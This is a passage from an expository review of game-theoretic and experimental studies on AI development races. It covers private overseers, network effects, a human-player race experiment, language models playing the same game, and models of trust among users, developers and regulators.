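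The scheme also limits over-regulation. Deep in the innovation zone, companies stay unsafe whoever oversees them, so thorough overseers make a loss and disappear. A government inspectorate with the same detection rate would remain. In the model, it removed all unsafe work from the dilemma zone but caused a far larger loss of welfare outside it. Bova and colleagues therefore count the private overseers' tendency to give up as an advantage when nobody knows which zone the race is in. This advantage depends on how the scheme is tuned, since much higher detection rates or payments brought over-regulation back. Companies' behaviour best matched what raised welfare at a detection rate of about 0.6.

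Whether oversight helps in the model depends on whose welfare is counted. As an illustration, Bova and colleagues took large language models to have a disaster risk of around 50 per cent and a speed advantage of around 4. At that speed the innovation zone extends to a risk of 75 per cent, so in the model oversight would mostly do harm. Readers may find it hard to accept that a 50 per cent chance of disaster calls for less oversight. The paper then adds harm to outsiders. When this harm was a fifth of the social benefit of getting the technology early, it already made oversight significantly better for welfare, and with large enough harms over-regulation was no longer an important concern. Bova and colleagues suggest that overseers could enforce voluntary pledges, but not that pledges could replace government targets, because pledging companies ignore harm to others.

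The scheme works only if the government can discover violations that the overseer missed, so the government needs monitoring of its own. In the journal version, turning 20 per cent of the payment into a bounty was enough to destabilise the system, and having 10 AI companies instead of 50 weakened the benefits. The second result is a problem for applying the scheme to advanced AI, where few companies compete. The model also leaves out collusion between overseers and the companies they inspect.

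Collusion is a practical worry now that states have begun to try private oversight. Connecticut's 2026 AI law sets up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five independent verification organisations, whose certificates would help companies in court. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under such arrangements developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers. Bova and colleagues likewise expect companies to pay more to overseers who are likely to judge them favourably. A vigilant incentive from the government would have to outweigh that money, and it might not if the prize at stake is large enough.

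### Networks

In all these models, any team can race and imitate any other. Real developers compete with only some other firms, though a few compete with very many. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) therefore places AS and AU teams on networks, where each team races and copies only its neighbours. One network is a square lattice of 1,024 teams with four neighbours each. The others are scale-free networks of 1,000 teams, where teams also average about four neighbours but a few hubs have far more.

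The lattice barely changed the results. On scale-free networks, safe work appeared at lower setback risks than before, and the dilemma zone of short races shrank but did not disappear. The effect was stronger in networks where a team's neighbours also tended to be neighbours of each other.

The likely reason is that a team's success is the sum of its earnings from all its races, so a hub looks more successful than its neighbours and they copy it. The hub then races against teams using its own strategy. At a setback risk of 0.6, a hub surrounded by imitators earns about 31 per tie if it is unsafe and 51 if it is safe. As with pledges, the outcome depends on how well a strategy does against itself. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's earnings by its number of ties, as one might if ties are costly to maintain, the results were nearly the same as on the lattice. The benefit therefore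 comes from inequality in total earnings, and from small teams copying large ones without considering whether their success is due to their safety policy or their size.

A regulator could also target the hubs, since there are few of them. Cimpeanu and colleagues fixed some teams permanently on AS, starting with the best connected. In short races with a risk of 0.5, converting the hubs sharply reduced unsafe work among the remaining teams, and converting teams with a middling number of ties added less. At a risk of 0.1, where unsafe work is collectively better, the same measure reduced it more gradually. The measure therefore still causes some over-regulation, but the loss is smaller than the gain in the dilemma zone. The model doesn't cover how the regulator would get the hubs to comply or who would compensate them for their losses. It also fits a large industry with many small followers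 better than a contest between a few leading laboratories, which all race each other.

Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that a small, well-connected minority can ease the tensions of a race under uncertainty in nearly all cases. This holds better for uncertainty about risk than about time. In long races, scale-free networks favoured unsafe work, mostly where it raised welfare but sometimes where it did not. Fixing just the team at the largest hub on AS was then usually enough to make the whole population safe. With a setback risk of 0.3 and a detection probability of 0.6, this left developers better off, but at a risk of 0.1 it eliminated unsafe work that would have benefited them.

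## Tests with human players and language-model agents

The results so far come from formulas and simulations. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play the race game for money. They recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched them in pairs. Each player took the role of a company and chose SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. After each round, both players saw each other's choice and both players' progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

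The speeds and the payoffs for each round matched the earlier example, so UNSAFE always earned more in the round and moved a player forward by 1.5 steps instead of 1. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average was nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. As in the original game, this risk rose in proportion to the share of UNSAFE rounds. Its maximum was fixed for each race at 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

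In this version of the game, speed determines who wins but does not shorten the race, and players keep their total earnings instead of an average per round. Two fast players therefore gain little from their speed, and two safe players have higher expected earnings than two fast ones once the maximum risk exceeds 13 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent in the original short race. The table gives expected earnings in units, calculated with the paper's formulas, and the share of players' choices from the second round on that were UNSAFE.

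| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe | Observed UNSAFE choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 56% |

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The main regressions cover 338 players and 2,888 decisions.

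### Risk made little difference

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses that players would play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that players' general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither. Players chose UNSAFE 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, and the sample was large enough to make a true difference of ten percentage points unlikely. The experiment measured attitudes to risk by having players choose among six gambles, from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70, and this choice did not predict how they played in the race.

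This result fits poorly with a theory in which the level of risk decides almost everything. If AS and AU were the only strategies, AU would be risk-dominant below a maximum risk of 66 per cent and AS above it, so a population of imitators should be mostly unsafe at 60 per cent and mostly safe at 90. The participants, however, each ran a single race and could not see which strategies had done well in other races and copy them. The experiment therefore tests how people play the game when they first meet it, but not how they would play after social learning.

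After seeing the first results, Fernández Domingos and Han added a treatment with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, because an updated model predicted clearer differences at low risk. Players in this treatment chose UNSAFE 64 per cent of the time. The difference between treatments was statistically significant in tests that compared players' average behaviour, though one caption in the paper reverses its direction. However, these tests treat the two members of a pair as independent, although they reacted to each other. In regressions that allow for this, the effect of the treatment is not significant, even before the players' earlier moves are included. The comparison is also weaker than one between randomly assigned groups, because the 10 per cent group was recruited later than the others. Of its members, 69 per cent were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the group at 60 per cent,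 though nationality did not predict unsafe play in the regressions.

### The rival's last move and the position in the race

In the main regressions, the best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. The coefficients for a rival's UNSAFE move range from 0.61 to 0.86, so the odds of an UNSAFE reply were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high as after a SAFE move. A player who chose UNSAFE half of the time after a SAFE move would choose it 65 to 70 per cent of the time after an UNSAFE one. Experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma also find that many players copy their opponent.

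The evidence that a rival's last move influences a player's next choice is weaker than it looks. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered regression accounts for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout. Its strongest predictor was the player's own last move, with players tending to switch to SAFE after an UNSAFE round, and the effect of the rival's move just missed significance (p = 0.057). Cause and effect are also hard to separate in a two-player race. If one player is stubbornly unsafe and the other copies, the copier's moves will predict the stubborn player's next choice without having influenced it.

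There is even weaker evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. The analysis of position was exploratory, so nobody had fixed in advance which effect to look for. The sum of the coefficients is the change in the log-odds of an UNSAFE choice for each step that a player is ahead, so a negative sum means that players who are behind are more likely to choose UNSAFE.

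| Moves in the previous round | Without the player's first move | With the player's first move |
|---|---|---|
| Both SAFE | −0.24 (p = 0.113) | −0.30 (p = 0.048) |
| Player SAFE, rival UNSAFE | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Player UNSAFE, rival SAFE | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Both UNSAFE | +0.25 | +0.21 |

The pattern in the title, that players who are behind choose UNSAFE more often, appears clearly only after rounds in which both players were safe. Those rounds were a minority, and the effect is significant in only one of the two full specifications. After a player's own UNSAFE move, the pattern reverses, and players who were ahead tended to be more unsafe. Being half a step behind after a safe round raises the chance of an UNSAFE choice by only about four percentage points, much less than an UNSAFE move by the rival does.

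One argument for the claim is that cautious people fall behind because they are cautious and probably stay cautious afterwards, which would hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. The negative coefficient does become larger when the regression controls for the player's first move, a rough sign of caution. An experiment that put players behind at random could settle the question.

Even then, players who are behind may be taking risks because of the payoffs, rather than from the "fear of falling behind" that Fernández Domingos and Han suggest. Under the rules of this race, a loser cannot suffer a setback. A player who is behind can therefore play UNSAFE and collect a higher income, with no risk unless the extra speed leads to a tie or a win.

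### A strategy that starts unsafe

Many players began with UNSAFE and then responded to their rival. None of the three strategies in the 2020 model behaves like this, so Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth, which they call "conditionally antisocial safe" (CAS). It starts with UNSAFE and then copies the rival's previous move.

CAS exploits a weakness in AS that did not show up with the original set of strategies. Against AS, CAS plays UNSAFE once and SAFE from then on, so it stays half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, its chance of a setback is only 10 per cent. It can expect about 99 units, whereas a second AS player would get 59. In the 2020 model, only AU could exploit a safe team, and it had to run the full risk to do so, which is why AS looked secure when the risk was high. When CAS is included, AS is not an equilibrium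 at any of the three levels of risk, and it almost vanishes from the simulated populations.

CS, which starts safe and then copies its opponent, is the only strategy in equilibrium with itself at a maximum risk of 90 per cent. This is partly because it falls half a step behind AU in the first round and never catches up, so it never faces a setback. It earns 16.6 units over nine rounds against AU, while an AU player that ties with another AU player can expect only 6.8. The original formulas also spared CS the setback risk when it lost to AU, and the rules of this game make that explicit. The safe outcome at high risk therefore depends partly on the assumption that an unsafe loser suffers no harm.

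With strong imitation, the four-strategy model leads to AU at 10 per cent, CAS at 60 and CS at 90, with UNSAFE shares of 99, 98 and 2 per cent. The volunteers' shares were far from these, at 64, 56 and 56 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han get a much better fit with weak imitation and frequent random changes of strategy, and they write that the model reproduces the treatment effect. This is weak support, because players who picked one of the four strategies at random would be UNSAFE half of the time, so a noisy enough version of the model will always come near the observed figures. The case for CAS rests on the logic of the game and on how players opened their races.

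### From volunteers to companies

The experiment gives some evidence about how people respond when they can see a rival cutting corners. Companies and governments seldom have such a clear view, and a developer may learn about a competitor's safety testing late or not at all. Its decisions take months, involve lawyers, investors and regulators, and concern sums that can determine whether it survives. The volunteers decided within two minutes, for a prize of £2, and their setbacks hurt nobody else. Fernández Domingos and Han list most of these limits themselves.

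They also recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, such as transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to safety. The experiment can't support this directly, because every participant had a rival and the same prize. There was no comparison group that developed the technology alone or for a smaller prize, so we can't tell how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. UNSAFE also paid more in every round, so people might have chosen it often even without a rival.

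### Language models in the same race

Some researchers hope that large language models, which can play the game at little cost, can stand in for human participants. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the two-player race with seven models and compared their first five rounds with those of the volunteers. The share of UNSAFE choices was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 for Claude Opus 5, 54 for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 for three Gemini models, compared with 56 for the volunteers.

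GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but no model matched the variation among human players. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns, human races covered all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two, which both start with the two players choosing safety. Sixty races by one model are thus a poor substitute for a sample of sixty people. The models also differed in what best predicted their choices. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for humans, it was the rival's last move. GPT-5-nano's choices depended most on the gap between the players, and those of two Gemini models depended most on the assigned risk.

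A language model may produce a sensible-looking race without reasoning correctly about the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and read off one-round payoffs without error, but it correctly worked out the current state of the race from past moves only 37 per cent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 per cent. Larger models may do better. Another test replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Retelling the game as a different story changed the model's behaviour when P stood for the safe action, but not when Q did.

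In races with three to five players, the effect of falling behind on GPT-5-nano's choices depended on the prompt. Under one prompt, it chose UNSAFE 33 per cent of the time when last and 20 per cent when leading, consistent with the idea that falling behind leads to risk-taking. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, it chose UNSAFE 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when leading. A researcher who had tried only one of these prompts could have reported its result as a finding about races.

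### Users, developers and regulators

Language models have also played a game about trust in regulation. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) left out the race in *Trust AI Regulation?* and modelled three populations that each learn by imitation. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI product, developers decide whether to comply with safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them.

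In their main example, a safe product is worth 4 to the user and a sale is worth 4 to the developer. Compliance costs the developer 0.5, and a regulator that enforces the rules fines an unsafe developer 1.5. The regulator earns 4 whenever a user adopts the product, for instance from a tax on sales. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5 in the cheap case and 5 in the expensive one.

Without further incentives, regulators never enforce the rules, because they earn 4 whether or not they do, and enforcement has a cost. Developers then have no reason to comply, and users adopt the product only if even an unsafe one is of some use to them. Alalawi and colleagues first added a reward for regulators that catch an unsafe developer. If unsafe products are still useful, a large enough reward can produce a cycle in which regulators enforce the rules, developers comply, regulators stop enforcing because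 there is nobody left to catch, and developers become unsafe again. Bounties for overseers fail in the same way in Bova and colleagues' model. If unsafe products do harm, trust never develops, because nobody adopts the product and there is nothing to reward.

Conditional trust works better. Suppose users know each regulator's record and adopt a product only if its regulator enforces the rules. A lax regulator then loses its income of 4, so enforcement is worth its cost of 0.5 even when every developer complies. Developers do comply, because the fine exceeds the cost of safety. But when enforcement costs 5, which is more than the regulator can earn from adoption, the arrangement breaks down. Conditional trust can then leave users worse off, because they forgo unsafe products that would still have been of some use. Alalawi and colleagues consider high costs plausible for advanced AI, where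 evaluators compete with developers for hardware and skilled staff, and they recommend public investment in the capacity to assess such systems.

Users need a way to find out who is reliable. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) found that media reports on developers can keep them working safely without a regulator, if the reports are accurate enough and neither the reports nor safety costs too much. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), commentators also pursue their own interests, and factual reporting collapses if accuracy has little effect on their reputation.

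In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model trust as users checking an AI system less often as they use it repeatedly. In their model, AI becomes both safe and widely used if the penalty for unsafe work exceeds the cost of safety and users can afford to check at least occasionally. If users trust blindly, developers can drift back to unsafe work.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large (both since superseded), play the game of users, developers and regulators. A prompt described the game and its payoffs and assigned one of the three roles. The same model played all three roles, without communication between them, for either one round or ten.

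In the one-round games, the two language models departed from the theory in opposite directions. When trust is conditional and enforcement costs little, the theory predicts that imitation leads to trust, compliance and enforcement. GPT-4o's choices matched this prediction, but Mistral Large mostly chose distrust, unsafe work and lax regulation. When enforcement costs a lot, the theory predicts that trust fails. Mistral Large's choices matched that prediction, while GPT-4o remained largely trusting. Over ten rounds, compliance and enforcement started high and declined with GPT-4o, whereas with Mistral Large they fell at first and then recovered.

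Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models combine the payoffs with what their training data contain about real users, companies and regulators. They also use the results to advise regulators, for example to keep the cost of regulation manageable. The theory already implies this advice, and the models add little to it when they give conflicting results on whether conditional trust helps at all. Such experiments are more informative about the models themselves, which matters if companies or public bodies let them take part in decisions. For example, an agency that had asked the two models whether publishing regulators' records would build trust could have received opposite answers.
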